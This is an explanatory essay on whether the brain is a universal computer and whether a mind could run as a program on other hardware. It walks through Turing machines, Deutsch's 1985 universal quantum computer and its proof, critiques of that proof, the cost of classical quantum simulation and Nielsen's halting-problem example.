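# Is the brain a universal computer, and could its state run as a program on other hardware?

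## The two questions and the ideas they need

Is the human brain a universal computer, and could a mind run as a program on another machine? Both questions draw on physics, computer science, neuroscience and philosophy. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. The second question underlies mind uploading, the proposal to scan a person's brain and run a program that reproduces it, in the hope that the person's mind runs with it. Someone can consistently answer yes to either question and no to the other, though people often treat them as one.

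David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, says yes to both. His reasoning about the second goes roughly like this:

1. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can simulate any physical system as finely as anyone likes.
2. The brain is a physical system.
3. So some program would do whatever a brain does.
4. So a mind could run on hardware other than a brain.

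The first three steps come from an essay of his that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He stated the fourth step most bluntly to the economist Tyler Cowen (2021): "there's nothing to me except this running program in my brain". He said that if that program stopped in his brain and ran somewhere else, he would have travelled there.

Each step needs its own evidence. Step 1 is a claim about the laws of physics, so it depends on theories such as quantum mechanics being right. The science writer Roger Highfield (2026) challenges it in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, warning against assuming that digital computation can reproduce anything a brain does. In a chaotic system small errors grow fast, so a program that rounds its numbers soon diverges from the system it simulates. This limits how well a program can predict what a particular brain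 will do next week. It's less clear that it matters for running a mind, since brains are noisy anyway and small molecular differences don't turn one person into another.

Step 2 seems obvious, but it helps only if nothing in the brain relies on physics that step 1 leaves out. Step 3 follows from the first two, but it establishes only that a program exists. It can be true even if nobody knows what the program is or has a machine big enough to run it.

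Step 4 needs an extra premise called substrate independence, the claim that a mind depends on how its processes are organised and not on the material that carries them out. Philosophers have debated this premise for decades, mostly with thought experiments about consciousness. Even Deutsch is unsure about a related question. He told Cowen that he doesn't entirely know whether two identical copies of him would be one person or two, and so doesn't entirely know whether he would step into a Star Trek transporter.

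None of the four steps requires the brain to be a universal computer. The evidence for that separate claim has to come from what people can compute.

### Turing machines and universality

The idea of a universal computer comes from the mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wanted an exact account of what someone can work out by following fixed rules. A "computer" was then a person doing a calculation, as Bédard (2025) points out in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, and Turing arrived at his machine by simplifying what that person does. He replaced the sheet of paper with a strip of squares, because the second dimension is convenient but not necessary. He allowed only a finite number of symbols, because among infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart. He limited the person's "states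 of mind" to a finite number for the same reason.

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule has four parts: the machine's current state, the symbol under the head, an action (write a symbol, or move one cell left or right), and the state to enter next. If no rule matches the current state and symbol, the machine halts.

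Here is a very small one. It adds one to a number written as a row of 1s, and it has two rules:

- In state A, on a 1: move right and stay in A.
- In state A, on a blank: write a 1 and go to state B.

The machine starts in state A on the first symbol of 111. The head moves right three times, reaches a blank, writes a 1 there and enters state B. Neither rule applies in state B, so the machine stops with 1111 on the tape, having added one to three.

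If the second rule is changed to "move right and stay in A", the head keeps moving right along the blank tape and never stops. That is obvious from the rules here, but Turing's work showed that no Turing machine can take any program and any input and report correctly whether the program will halt. In Bédard's version of the proof, we suppose that such a machine exists and use it to build a second machine. Given a program's description, the second machine runs forever if that program halts when fed its own description, and halts if it doesn't. Given its own description, the second machine would halt exactly if it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so the supposed machine can't exist. A device that could answer the halting question for every program would be doing hypercomputation, which means computing something no Turing machine can.

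Universality depends on being able to write a machine's rules as text. In Bédard's scheme, the adding machine needs names for seven things (two states, three symbols and two moves), so three bits per name are enough. Each rule takes twelve bits, and the whole machine takes twenty-four, plus a short header. Every Turing machine can be written as a string of bits in this way, and the strings can be put in a numbered list. A universal machine U receives a machine's number *i* and an input *x*. It rebuilds rule list *i* on one stretch of its own tape, keeps a copy of the other machine's tape on another stretch, and then looks up and applies one rule at a time. In symbols, U(*i*, *x*) = Tᵢ(*x*) for every *i* and every *x*, where Tᵢ is the *i*-th machine on the list.

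Many systems are universal in this sense. Bédard lists Python, the typesetting language TeX, Conway's Game of Life and Minecraft. They differ greatly in speed and convenience, but they can all compute the same functions. Deutsch, talking to Naval (2024) in *The Deutsch Files II*, applied this to visitors from Alpha Centauri. He said their computers might be faster than ours and have more memory, but would have no other advantage.

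No physical object has the unlimited tape that universality requires. A laptop and a brain both run out of memory, so strictly speaking neither is universal. By convention, though, a machine is called universal if speed and memory are its *only* limits. Deutsch relies on this convention in *David Deutsch* when he tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that every hardware limit on human thought comes down to those two, and that people could add more of both. The convention is fine for asking what's possible in principle, but it doesn't help determine what a real machine could finish. Deutsch's example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, which has instances nobody could solve in the age of the universe.

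### From Turing in 1936 to Deutsch in 1985

The logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at an equivalent definition of computability, also in 1936. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a step-by-step procedure can compute. It isn't a theorem, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion. The best reason to believe it is that very different attempts to define the notion precisely have all led to the same set of functions.

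The Church-Turing thesis is about procedures that a person could follow with pencil and paper. It doesn't cover rivers or livers, or what neurons do when nobody is following a procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, misunderstandings of the thesis are common in writing on the philosophy of mind, and it is easy to mistake a claim about every procedure for a claim about every object.

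Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, made that move openly and treated it as a new claim about physics. His version, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, is that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. Working by finite means requires that at each step only a finite part of the machine moves, that its motion depends only on a finite part, and that the rule for the motion can be stated finitely.

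What can be computed depends on physics as well as logic. Bédard illustrates this with the Zeno machine, which does its first operation in half a second, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth, and so on, completing infinitely many operations in one second. In theory, it computes more than any Turing machine. Logic doesn't forbid it, and the only reason to exclude it from an account of what can be computed is that nobody can build one. Deutsch similarly argues that pocket calculators work because the laws of physics happen to allow objects that add, and that under other laws addition would be non-computable.

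The 1985 paper also describes the universal quantum computer, a machine whose memory obeys quantum theory and which can imitate any other quantum computer as closely as desired. Deutsch argued there that known physics is compatible with his principle if this machine replaces Turing's. It computes the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine does. Bédard notes that an ordinary Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, though the running time may grow exponentially. So if the brain turned out to use quantum computation, that would affect how long a simulation takes, but not whether one is possible.

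In 2012 Deutsch wrote that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a program able to do the full range of thinking that people can do) "must be possible", because universality follows from the laws of physics. In the same essay he dismissed six decades of AI research as no progress at all. He wrote this before large language models, but his argument that AGI is possible doesn't depend on that judgment. In *The Deutsch Files III* (Naval, 2024), he says his proof shows that Turing's conjecture is true in physics if quantum theory is true. He adds that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of what AGI is. So he argues that AGI is possible, using the proof as one premise, but he hasn't proved it.

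### Simulable, a computer, a universal computer

The sentence "the brain is a computer" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people meaning different ones.

The weakest claim is that the brain is simulable, meaning that some program can imitate it. If Deutsch's principle holds, this is true of brains, trees and garages alike.

Deutsch's 1985 paper defines a computing machine broadly, as any physical system that goes from one of a set of labelled input states to one of a set of labelled output states, so almost anything qualifies. Most people who say the brain is a computer mean something stronger, that it works by handling representations according to rules, much as a program does. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta disputes this stronger claim in *Why the brain is not a computer*, on Kensy Cooperrider's podcast (2026). Someone can agree with her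 and still think the brain can be simulated, just as a meteorologist can simulate a storm without supposing that the storm calculates anything.

The strongest is that the brain is a *universal* computer, able to run any program at all within its limits of speed and memory.

Brett Hall, Naval's co-interviewer, asked Deutsch why the brain is a computer and a tree is not, if a Turing machine can capture what a tree does. Deutsch answered that a tree isn't a general-purpose computer. You can regard it as a computer, but it computes whatever trees do. Nobody can program a tree to run a spreadsheet, but a person can follow the adding machine's two rules and then follow a different list of rules.

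So being simulable doesn't make a system universal, nor does being universal make it simulable. A Zeno machine would be universal because it could run every ordinary program, but no Turing machine could simulate everything it does. If brains were like this, people could follow any program you gave them, and uploading would still fail on ordinary computers. Evidence that people can do universal computation is therefore not evidence that a computer can simulate a person.

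A phone is a universal computer, but that doesn't make it intelligent. In his conversation with Patel, Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could hold a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. If he is right, the difference between apes and people is in the program.

These distinctions also explain why Deutsch and the philosopher John Searle seem to be arguing about different claims. Searle has compared the computer view of the mind with older fashions for comparing it to steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch defends step 1, replying that universality is not a metaphor because it follows from known physics. But Searle (2002) already grants that a computer could simulate the operations of the brain, and calls this obvious. He objects to step 4, because he denies that running the right program is enough for having a mind.

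### Simulating behaviour and emulating a mechanism

A program can produce the same outputs as a system without working the same way inside. For example, one program might add whole numbers from 0 to 99 digit by digit, carrying where needed, while another looks up each sum in a table of all 10,000 answers. Both give the same results, but only the first contains anything that corresponds to carrying, and only the first can easily be extended to larger numbers.

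By Deutsch's definition, a program is a "perfect simulation" of a system if it turns the computer into a black box that nobody could tell from the original by preparing inputs and measuring outputs. How much the program must reproduce depends on what the box replaces. If it replaces a whole person, with questions going in and answers coming out, a program built like the lookup table might pass. If a box replaces each small piece of the brain, the program must also reproduce the interactions between the pieces. In conversation with Patel, Deutsch applies the idea to one part of the brain. He imagines someone born without the bit of brain needed for love, and an artificial part that computes which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. He says the rest of the brain couldn't detect the difference.

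Whole brain emulation takes the small-box approach throughout. An emulation is a program that reproduces a particular brain's components and their causal interactions at a chosen level of detail. A chatbot trained on someone's letters might imitate their conversation well, but it wouldn't be an emulation of them. The difference matters for uploading because most arguments that a mind would survive the transfer depend on the assumption that the program keeps the brain's causal organisation as well as its output.

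### What there is to copy

The relevant components are mostly neurons, cells that carry electrical signals. A human brain has about 86 billion of them. A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell fires a brief pulse that travels down a long fibre to synapses, the junctions with other cells. At most synapses, the pulse releases a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. Some synapses have a stronger effect than others, and their strengths change with experience. Most neuroscientists think much of learning happens this way. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

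A connectome captures only part of a brain's state, like a circuit diagram without the component values. A fuller description would add the strength of every synapse and the voltage of every cell at a given instant. It might also need the concentrations of hormones and other signalling chemicals, the number and type of channels in each membrane, which genes are active, and what the brain's many non-neuronal cells are doing. Neuroscientists have not agreed on what the description must include. In physics, the complete state would include the quantum description of every particle, and Deutsch's principle covers systems described in that much detail. Anyone hoping to upload a person is assuming that far less detail will be enough.

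The fastest-changing parts of the brain's state may matter least for keeping a person's memories. Sleep, seizures and general anaesthesia all disrupt the momentary pattern of firing, yet people wake with their character and most of their long-term memories intact. Whatever stores these must change more slowly than the firing. It could be the strengths of synapses, or molecules inside the cell that no wiring map records.

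## Mathematical proof: what Deutsch showed about simulating physical systems

The first step of Deutsch's argument, that a universal computer can simulate any physical system, comes from his 1985 paper. The paper proves a narrower claim about quantum computers, which takes a little quantum theory to explain.

### Qubits and unitary evolution

A qubit is the simplest quantum system you can make a yes-or-no measurement on. An electron's spin is an example, because measuring it along any direction gives one of two results. If we label the results 0 and 1, the qubit's state before the measurement is a combination of the two, a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are complex numbers called amplitudes. The chance of measuring 0 is |a|², the chance of measuring 1 is |b|², and they add up to 1.

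For much of what follows, a and b can be real numbers, so the state is cos θ|0⟩ + sin θ|1⟩ for some angle θ. The angle can take any value and changes smoothly, but measuring the qubit has only two possible results. Deutsch (2002) emphasizes this combination in *It from Qubit* because discrete information fits awkwardly into classical physics, where every quantity varies continuously.

Describing two qubits takes four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and describing L qubits takes 2^L. Most joint states can't be split into a separate state for each qubit. In the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, each qubit gives 0 or 1 at random when measured, but the two results always match. Physicists call such qubits entangled.

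An isolated quantum system evolves unitarily, which means that its probabilities always add up to one and the change is reversible and linear. Because the change is linear, what happens to |0⟩ and |1⟩ determines what happens to every combination of them. A unitary change can change the angle θ, and it can multiply one amplitude by a complex number of size one, called a phase. A phase doesn't affect the result of measuring for 0 or 1 immediately, but it affects how amplitudes add up or cancel later.

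### The principle, phrase by phrase

Before defining simulation, Deutsch defines when two machines are "computationally equivalent" under a labelling. The labelling gives a label to each way of preparing the machine, which is the input, and to each pair of a measurement and a possible result, which is the output. Inputs and outputs are labelled differently because an experimenter can prepare a quantum system in any permitted state but can't, in general, find out by measurement which state it is in.

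Two machines are equivalent if matching preparations followed by matching measurements always give the same probabilities, even if the results of individual runs differ. Two fair coins are equivalent in this sense, although they often land differently.

A computer perfectly simulates a system if some program makes the computer equivalent to the system. Deutsch's principle is that "every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated by a universal model computing ..."

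"Finitely realizable" systems include any object that someone could experiment on. The "model" machine can be an idealisation, such as one with unlimited memory, provided physics permits it and it has a finite description. "Finite means" covers the three conditions in the previous section and also requires every step to last at least some minimum time, which excludes the Zeno machine. The labelling needs a finite description too, because otherwise the labels could already contain the answers the computer is supposed to work out.

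No experiment could refute the principle directly. If a system seemed impossible to simulate, there would always be infinitely many programs left to try. Deutsch says the conservation of energy and the third law of thermodynamics are in the same position. A well-tested theory that contradicts such a principle can refute it.

Classical physics contradicts Deutsch's principle, at least if the computer is a Turing machine. A billiard ball's position in classical physics is a real number, and there are more real numbers than finite strings of symbols. So there must be different positions that no finite input can distinguish, even though the balls would go on to behave differently. Programmers approximate the positions with finer and finer grids, which is good enough for weather forecasts but isn't perfect simulation as Deutsch defines it. Deutsch had therefore already conceded Highfield's complaint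 about digital machines and chaos, for a classical world. He took it as one reason to look for a fully quantum computer, but wrote that the more urgent reason was that classical physics is false.

### The universal quantum computer

Deutsch's machine, Q, has a processor with a fixed number of qubits and a memory consisting of an endless row of qubits. Each computation uses only a finite stretch of the row. A separate variable holds the address of the current memory qubit. In each step, the processor interacts with that qubit, and the address moves by one place. The same unitary rule governs every step.

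Programming Q means preparing part of its memory in a suitable state. The "universal quantum simulator" that Richard Feynman described in 1982 is instead a lattice of spins, and the user sets the interactions between them to match the system being simulated. Deutsch agreed that Feynman's lattice could imitate many systems, but he didn't count it as a computer because Feynman's model left out whatever sets the interactions.

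A Turing machine halts when its state stops changing, but the quantum machine Q takes unitary steps, which are reversible, so its state never stops changing after a non-trivial computation. The user cannot keep checking the memory either, because that would disturb the computation. Deutsch therefore reserves one processor qubit as a flag. The program changes it from 0 to 1 when it finishes, and the user observes only that qubit.

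Q can do everything a Turing machine can do, plus eight operations on single qubits. Four of them turn the amplitudes or shift a phase by a fixed angle α, and the other four undo these. The angle can be any irrational multiple of π. Repeated turns by such an angle never land on the same position twice and come as close as you like to every angle, whereas a rational multiple would only cycle through a finite set of positions.

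One radian is a suitable choice for α. Suppose a program has to take a qubit from |0⟩ to a state with a 0.3 chance of giving 1. That requires sin²θ = 0.3, so θ is about 0.58 radians. No whole number of one-radian turns gives exactly that chance, but ten turns come close, since 10 radians is three half-turns plus about 0.575 radians. A half-turn only reverses the sign of both amplitudes, which doesn't change the probabilities, so the chance of getting 1 is sin²(10), or about 0.296. Longer runs can bring the chance as close to 0.3 as needed.

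### Building any transformation out of simple ones

The central theorem of the paper says that Q can carry out any unitary transformation on any number of qubits L, to any accuracy short of perfection. Deutsch sketches a proof by induction. The one-qubit case follows from the eight operations. He then assumes the result for L − 1 qubits and builds up the case of L:

1. Q can shuffle the 2^L strings of 0s and 1s in any way, because shuffling is ordinary reversible computing, which a Turing machine can do.
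2. Q can give each string any phase. By assumption it can already do this with L − 1 qubits, but that gives the same phase to any two strings that differ only in the qubit it ignores. Shuffling lets Q choose which strings to pair up. To shift the phase of 11 alone by φ, for instance, Q shifts 01 and 11 by φ/2, then 10 and 11 by φ/2, then 01 and 10 by −φ/2. The shifts to 01 and 10 cancel out, and 11 ends up shifted by φ.
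3. Q can turn any state into all zeros. Sort the state by its first qubit, as c₀|0⟩|ψ₀⟩ + c₁|1⟩|ψ₁⟩. By assumption, one program turns ψ₀ into zeros and another does the same for ψ₁. Q runs the first program where the first qubit is 0 and the second where it is 1. This leaves (c₀|0⟩ + c₁|1⟩)|00…0⟩, and a one-qubit operation finishes the job.
4. Every unitary transformation has 2^L perpendicular states, its eigenvectors, that it merely multiplies by a phase. Q takes them one at a time. It turns the eigenvector into all zeros, applies the right phase to all zeros, and then runs step 3 backwards. The other eigenvectors come through unchanged. Once Q has dealt with all of them, it has performed the whole transformation.

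The last step runs through 2^L eigenvectors, so the construction proves that a program exists, but the program is impractically long for large L. In 2002 Deutsch made a stronger claim, that a quantum computer can simulate any physical system with resources that grow at most polynomially with the system's complexity. Polynomial growth, such as the square or cube of the system's size, is far slower than the growth of 2^L.

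Yu Shi, a physicist at Cambridge, found gaps in the sketch and described them in *Remarks on Universal Quantum Computer*. Shi objects to step 3, where Deutsch assumes that if two programs exist, then so does a program that runs whichever of them applies. Even if that program exists, Shi says, the argument works only if both branches finish after the same number of steps. Deutsch also assumes that any two programs can run one after the other, and Shi finds no proof of that either. The halt flag has a related problem, which Shi credits to Myers. If different inputs take different times, the flag can become entangled with the data, and checking it then spoils the computation. Shi concludes that Deutsch defined a universal quantum Turing machine without really proving that one exists.

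Later work repaired much of this. The computer scientists Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani built a machine that can simulate any other quantum Turing machine to any chosen accuracy and for any number of steps, with only a polynomial slowdown. Shi had doubts about their construction too, but Müller's *Strongly Universal Quantum Turing Machines and Invariance of Kolmogorov Complexity* treats it as sound. The Bernstein–Vazirani machine needs the number of steps in advance. Müller proved that there is a machine that doesn't need this number, simulates the other machine until it halts, and then halts too. The proof uses the fact that inputs with different halting times are perfectly distinguishable, so the halting time is classical information that the machine can handle separately from the rest.

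All of these simulations are still approximate. In *Deutsch's Universal Quantum Turing Machine (Revisited)*, Fouché, Heidema and colleagues think "universal" is therefore misleading, since a universal Turing machine simulates other Turing machines exactly and can run for any length of time. In their view, nobody had established true universality for quantum Turing machines. Their objection to the word is fair, but it matters much less for simulating physical objects. People usually want to know what a physical object will do over a set time, to a stated accuracy, and Bernstein and Vazirani's kind of universality covers that.

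Most researchers now avoid the halting problem by working with circuits, where a fixed sequence of operations, called gates, acts on the qubits. Shi accepts that gates of one type, used repeatedly, can generate any unitary transformation. Deutsch notes in the 2002 essay that almost any two-qubit gate can do this.

### How heat makes a perfect simulation possible

The simulations so far are only approximate, but the principle requires systems to be simulated "perfectly". A theorem in Nielsen and Chuang's *Programmable quantum gate arrays* also seems to be an obstacle. They considered a fixed circuit that takes one set of qubits as data and another as a program, and showed that programs producing different unitary operations must be in perfectly distinguishable states. A program of n qubits has at most 2^n such states, so it can select at most 2^n operations. Since there are infinitely many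 operations, no finite circuit of this kind can perform them all exactly. However, *Classical programmability is enough for quantum circuits universality in approximate sense* describes fixed circuits that approximate any operation as closely as desired, using programs made of ordinary bits.

Deutsch accepts in the 1985 paper that Q can't perfectly simulate an ideal closed system, one isolated from its surroundings. He still claims that Q can perfectly simulate real systems, because he argues that none of them is closed. According to the third law of thermodynamics, no finite process can cool anything to absolute zero. Deutsch infers from this that every real object is always somewhat correlated with its surroundings and keeps exchanging heat and information with them.

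Describing such an object requires a density matrix, a table of numbers that gives the probabilities of the results of any measurement on the object alone. For a qubit with a 0.3 chance of being 1, the diagonal entries are 0.7 and 0.3. If the qubit is isolated and in the state cos θ|0⟩ + sin θ|1⟩, each of the other two entries is √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46. Contact with the surroundings can shrink those two entries towards zero. If they reach zero, the qubit behaves like a biased coin, and no experiment on it alone would reveal anything quantum.

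Describing how an open system changes over time requires a rule that turns one density matrix into another. Deutsch gets this rule by letting the system and its surroundings evolve unitarily together and then ignoring the surroundings. The rule can't be exactly unitary, since that would require perfect isolation. It also can't make any transition strictly impossible, because a stray bit of heat might always cause that transition. Rules that are exactly unitary or forbid a transition lie on the edge of the set of conceivable rules. The physically possible rules exclude this edge and so form an open set, which means that each one is surrounded by a small margin of other possible rules.

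The margin lets Q simulate a rule exactly even when Q can compute only approximations to that rule. As an analogy, if we mark every point in a rimless disc whose two coordinates are both fractions, there are marked points as close as you like to any spot, but most points are unmarked. Every point of the disc still lies inside some triangle with marked corners, so it is an exact weighted average of those corners. This would fail for a point on the rim, which isn't an average of other points in the disc. The marked points correspond to rules that Q can compute. To simulate another rule, Q picks at random from a finite set of computable rules, with the right weights, and runs the one it picks. The statistics then match the target rule's exactly, although no single run follows that rule.

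The weights can be any real numbers, and Q must also reproduce them exactly. The eight operations can only approximate them, so Deutsch puts the number into the program. One of the program's qubits starts in the state cos θ|0⟩ + sin θ|1⟩, and Q uses it to produce a bit that is 1 with probability exactly sin²θ. Every value of θ gives a valid program. This is consistent with Nielsen and Chuang's theorem because the different programs choose among operations at random rather than each performing its own unitary operation.

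For example, many synapses release their chemical transmitter only some of the time when a pulse arrives. We can model one that releases it with probability 0.3, ignoring everything else about it. To simulate this perfectly, a program prepares a qubit with sin²θ = 0.3 (θ ≈ 0.58 radians), measures it when a pulse arrives, and signals a release if the result is 1. It needs a fresh qubit for each pulse, because reusing one would make the results correlated. Nobody could distinguish the simulation from the synapse by sending in pulses and counting releases, no matter how many pulses they sent.

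That program includes an angle with infinitely many decimal places, so nobody can write it out in full. Someone who types 0.58 gets a release probability of about 0.3003. It would take millions of pulses to notice the difference, and typing more digits would shrink that difference.

A finite program can reproduce a release probability of 0.3 exactly. In binary, 0.3 is 0.0100110011…, with the pattern 0011 repeating. The program generates random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and compares them in order with these digits. It stops at the first mismatch and signals a release if the random bit is 0 and the digit is 1. The chance of that is exactly 0.3, and the program needs two random bits on average. Deutsch points out that programs of this kind can produce any probability whose digits a Turing machine can compute. The continuous angle is therefore needed only for probabilities whose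 digits no program could generate. Almost all real numbers are like that, but no finite set of measurements could show that a synapse's release probability is one of them.

### What the theorem is a theorem about

Deutsch showed in 1985 that Q can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, meaning one with a finite number of perfectly distinguishable states. He concluded from this that quantum theory is compatible with his principle. He wrote that the question of whether every finite object in nature fits that description "must remain open" until physicists know more about the universe's state space and dynamics.

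Deutsch also calls the result a proof of Turing's conjecture. In *The Mathematicians' Misconception* (2018), he recalls that the paper's referee wouldn't accept this. Turing had written of functions that "would naturally be regarded as computable", and the referee took "naturally" to refer to mathematical intuition, whereas Deutsch took it to refer to nature. They settled on calling the result a principle instead of a conjecture, and other people, including Michael Nielsen, later added Deutsch's name to it. Nielsen's *Interesting problems* uses the name "Church-Turing-Deutsch Principle" and presents it as one of the most interesting open problems in science.

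A few years after the paper, Deutsch gave a talk in Oxford arguing that logic alone could not prove Turing's conjecture, but that it could be proved to be a property of quantum mechanics. Robin Gandy, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, stood up afterward and said, "I've never heard such a load of rubbish in my life." At dinner he conceded that there might be a grain of truth in it. The two discussed it later but never agreed.

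The quarrel is partly about words, but it affects how much the proof can support. A theorem derived from quantum theory is only as secure as quantum theory, and Deutsch himself expects a better theory to replace it one day. It is a separate question what the theorem's assumptions leave out and whether a brain satisfies them.

### Programs and physical systems

Deutsch comes close to saying that programs and physical systems correspond one-to-one. In *Physics, Philosophy and Quantum Technology*, he writes that a universal quantum computer's possible motions correspond "in a suitable sense" to those of all possible physical objects. He adds that the study of all physical objects is "just isomorphic to" the study of all programs for such a computer. Two things are isomorphic if they have the same structure.

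The correspondence between programs and physical systems is not literally one-to-one in either direction. Many programs can simulate the same system. For example, adding an instruction to the synapse program that flips a spare qubit, then another that flips it back, makes a different program with exactly the same behaviour, and there are infinitely many such variations. One program can also simulate many systems. The synapse program matches a biased coin that lands heads three times in ten, provided the labels pair heads with release.

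The suitable sense has to be a match between classes of programs and classes of physical systems. Programs that give the same statistics under a labelling form one class, and systems that do so form another. Each class of systems then corresponds to one class of programs. Every program trivially has a matching system, because a computer running the program is itself a physical system. The theorem is needed to show that every system has a matching program.

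Even the match between classes needs programs with an angle that can vary continuously. If only programs that can be written out in finitely many symbols count, there are no more of them than there are whole numbers, while the possible release probabilities alone form a continuum. Most systems would then have no program that matches them exactly, only an endless series of programs that come closer and closer.

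With suitable labels, almost anything counts as a computer. Deutsch (2008) says in *What is Computation?* that this alone gives us no understanding, because it would be true whatever the world was like. But he finds it remarkable that a single machine can be programmed to do all of their computations.

These classes are too broad for uploading because they group together programs that work differently, such as the digit-by-digit adding program and the lookup table. In the 2002 essay, Deutsch says that quantum computers also have the stronger ability to mimic the events inside a system, place by place and in as much detail as anyone likes. He says most users wouldn't care about this, but he takes an exception from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. People run uploaded minds in a virtual world of their own, and an optimising program keeps replacing pieces of code with shorter ones that have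 the same effect. Eventually it deletes the entire simulation, including the minds, and reports that the program "generates no output". This deletion is correct if programs are judged only by their inputs and outputs.

The correspondence also doesn't cover everything in physics. A universal quantum computer that can run a program for an egg breaking can also run the process backwards, with the egg reassembling itself. The theory of computation doesn't distinguish the process that happens from the one that doesn't. Deutsch concludes from this that physics needs a further theory of what can be built and with what resources. It also leads him to reject the idea that the universe is a program running on some larger computer. A program could run on any universal hardware, so people inside it couldn't learn about the physics of the machine running it.

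### What an ordinary computer would need

The machine in the theorem is a quantum computer, but an ordinary computer can compute the same probabilities. The direct method is to store all 2^L amplitudes and update them gate by gate. For a gate on one qubit, the computer divides the amplitudes into pairs and multiplies each pair by a table of four numbers. Finally, it uses a random number generator to pick results with the right probabilities.

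The one thing a classical simulation can't reproduce is how entangled particles behave when they are measured far apart. Suppose two people in distant places each have one particle of an entangled pair, and each decides at the last moment what to measure. John Bell proved in 1964 that two separate classical computers, standing in for the particles, can't produce the right correlations unless they communicate. A classical program running in a single place can still predict those correlations. The limitation would matter for a simulated brain only if the brain shared entangled particles with something outside it.

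The serious difficulty is the amount of memory and data transfer required. Each amplitude is a complex number, which takes 16 bytes at normal precision. Fifty qubits have 2⁵⁰ amplitudes, or about 10¹⁵, so storing them takes about 18 petabytes. De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, were the first to simulate a universal quantum computer of that size. They used 16,384 of the processors in the German supercomputer JUPITER, which together had only an eighth of the memory needed. They made the state fit by storing each amplitude in two bytes, which generally loses some precision. Even then, many gates required sending half of all the amplitudes across the machine's network.

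Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed, so doubling a machine's memory lets it simulate exactly one more qubit. Simulating a hundred qubits at normal precision would need about 2 × 10³¹ bytes. *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) lists the same group's program as the only one in its comparison shown to work beyond 42 qubits.

These figures are for arbitrary circuits, and many specific circuits need far fewer computing resources. If the qubits are only weakly entangled, tensor networks can store the state in a compressed form. De Raedt and colleagues cite one such program that computed a small fraction of the amplitudes for circuits of up to 100 qubits. They also discuss Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring numbers. The largest number their general-purpose simulator has factored with it is 65,531, which took 48 simulated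 qubits. A program written for the task factored 549,755,813,701.

The computing resources needed to simulate a brain therefore depend on how much of its quantum state matters. Fifty bits can describe fifty on-off components in definite states, but describing fifty qubits in a general entangled state takes about 10¹⁵ amplitudes. Deutsch expects the brain to need relatively few resources. In the 2002 essay, he calls it a universal classical computer and sees no reason to think that simulating it would take a quantum computer.

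## How far the proof reaches: its assumptions and its application to a brain

Deutsch and his critics disagree about whether he proved his principle. In 2024 he told Naval that he had proved Turing's conjecture true in physics if quantum theory is true, yet his 1985 paper left open whether nature obeys the principle. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith call the principle a conjecture about physics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They think AGI is mathematically impossible, and they want to rebut the argument that because a brain is a physical system, a computer can do whatever a brain does.

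Both sides are partly right, because the 1985 theorem covers only systems with a finite-dimensional state space, while the principle covers every object anyone could experiment on. Deriving the principle from the theorem requires assuming that all such objects have finite-dimensional state spaces, and quantum theory doesn't imply this. In the textbook theory, even a single particle on a line has an infinite-dimensional state space, because there are infinitely many places it could be.

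So Deutsch needs to assume more than that quantum theory is true. In *Interesting problems*, Nielsen points out that quantum mechanics is a framework for building theories, not a complete theory. He thinks the principle has to be tested against particular theories, such as the standard model of particle physics and general relativity. As far as he knew, it was an open question whether the principle holds for either, though he knew of no seriously proposed theory that violates it.

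### A quantum process that would solve the halting problem

Without the extra premise, quantum theory permits processes that no computer could simulate. Nielsen describes one in *Computable functions, quantum measurements, and quantum dynamics* (1997). It needs a system with an infinite list of distinguishable states, |0⟩, |1⟩, |2⟩ and so on. One such system is light of a single frequency in a mirrored box, where |x⟩ means that the box contains x photons.

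Now number all possible computer programs, and ask of each whether it halts when its input is its own number. Nielsen's process, U, shuffles the states according to the answers. It sends the numbers of programs that never halt to 0, 2, 4 and so on, in order, and the numbers of programs that halt to 1, 3, 5 and so on. Suppose, purely for illustration, that programs 0, 3 and 4 halt and programs 1 and 2 don't. Then U makes these changes:

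|0⟩ → |1⟩, |1⟩ → |0⟩, |2⟩ → |2⟩, |3⟩ → |3⟩, |4⟩ → |5⟩

To find out whether program 4 halts, you would put four photons in the box, let U act, and count the photons. An odd number would mean the program halts. The same method would work for every program, so the box would perform hypercomputation.

U is unitary because it only rearranges the states, mapping exactly one state to each. The basic postulates of quantum theory require only that U be unitary, not that anyone could compute it. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, see no contradiction between this and Deutsch's result, because Deutsch was describing quantum Turing machines, which follow a finite rule, while Nielsen was describing everything the postulates allow.

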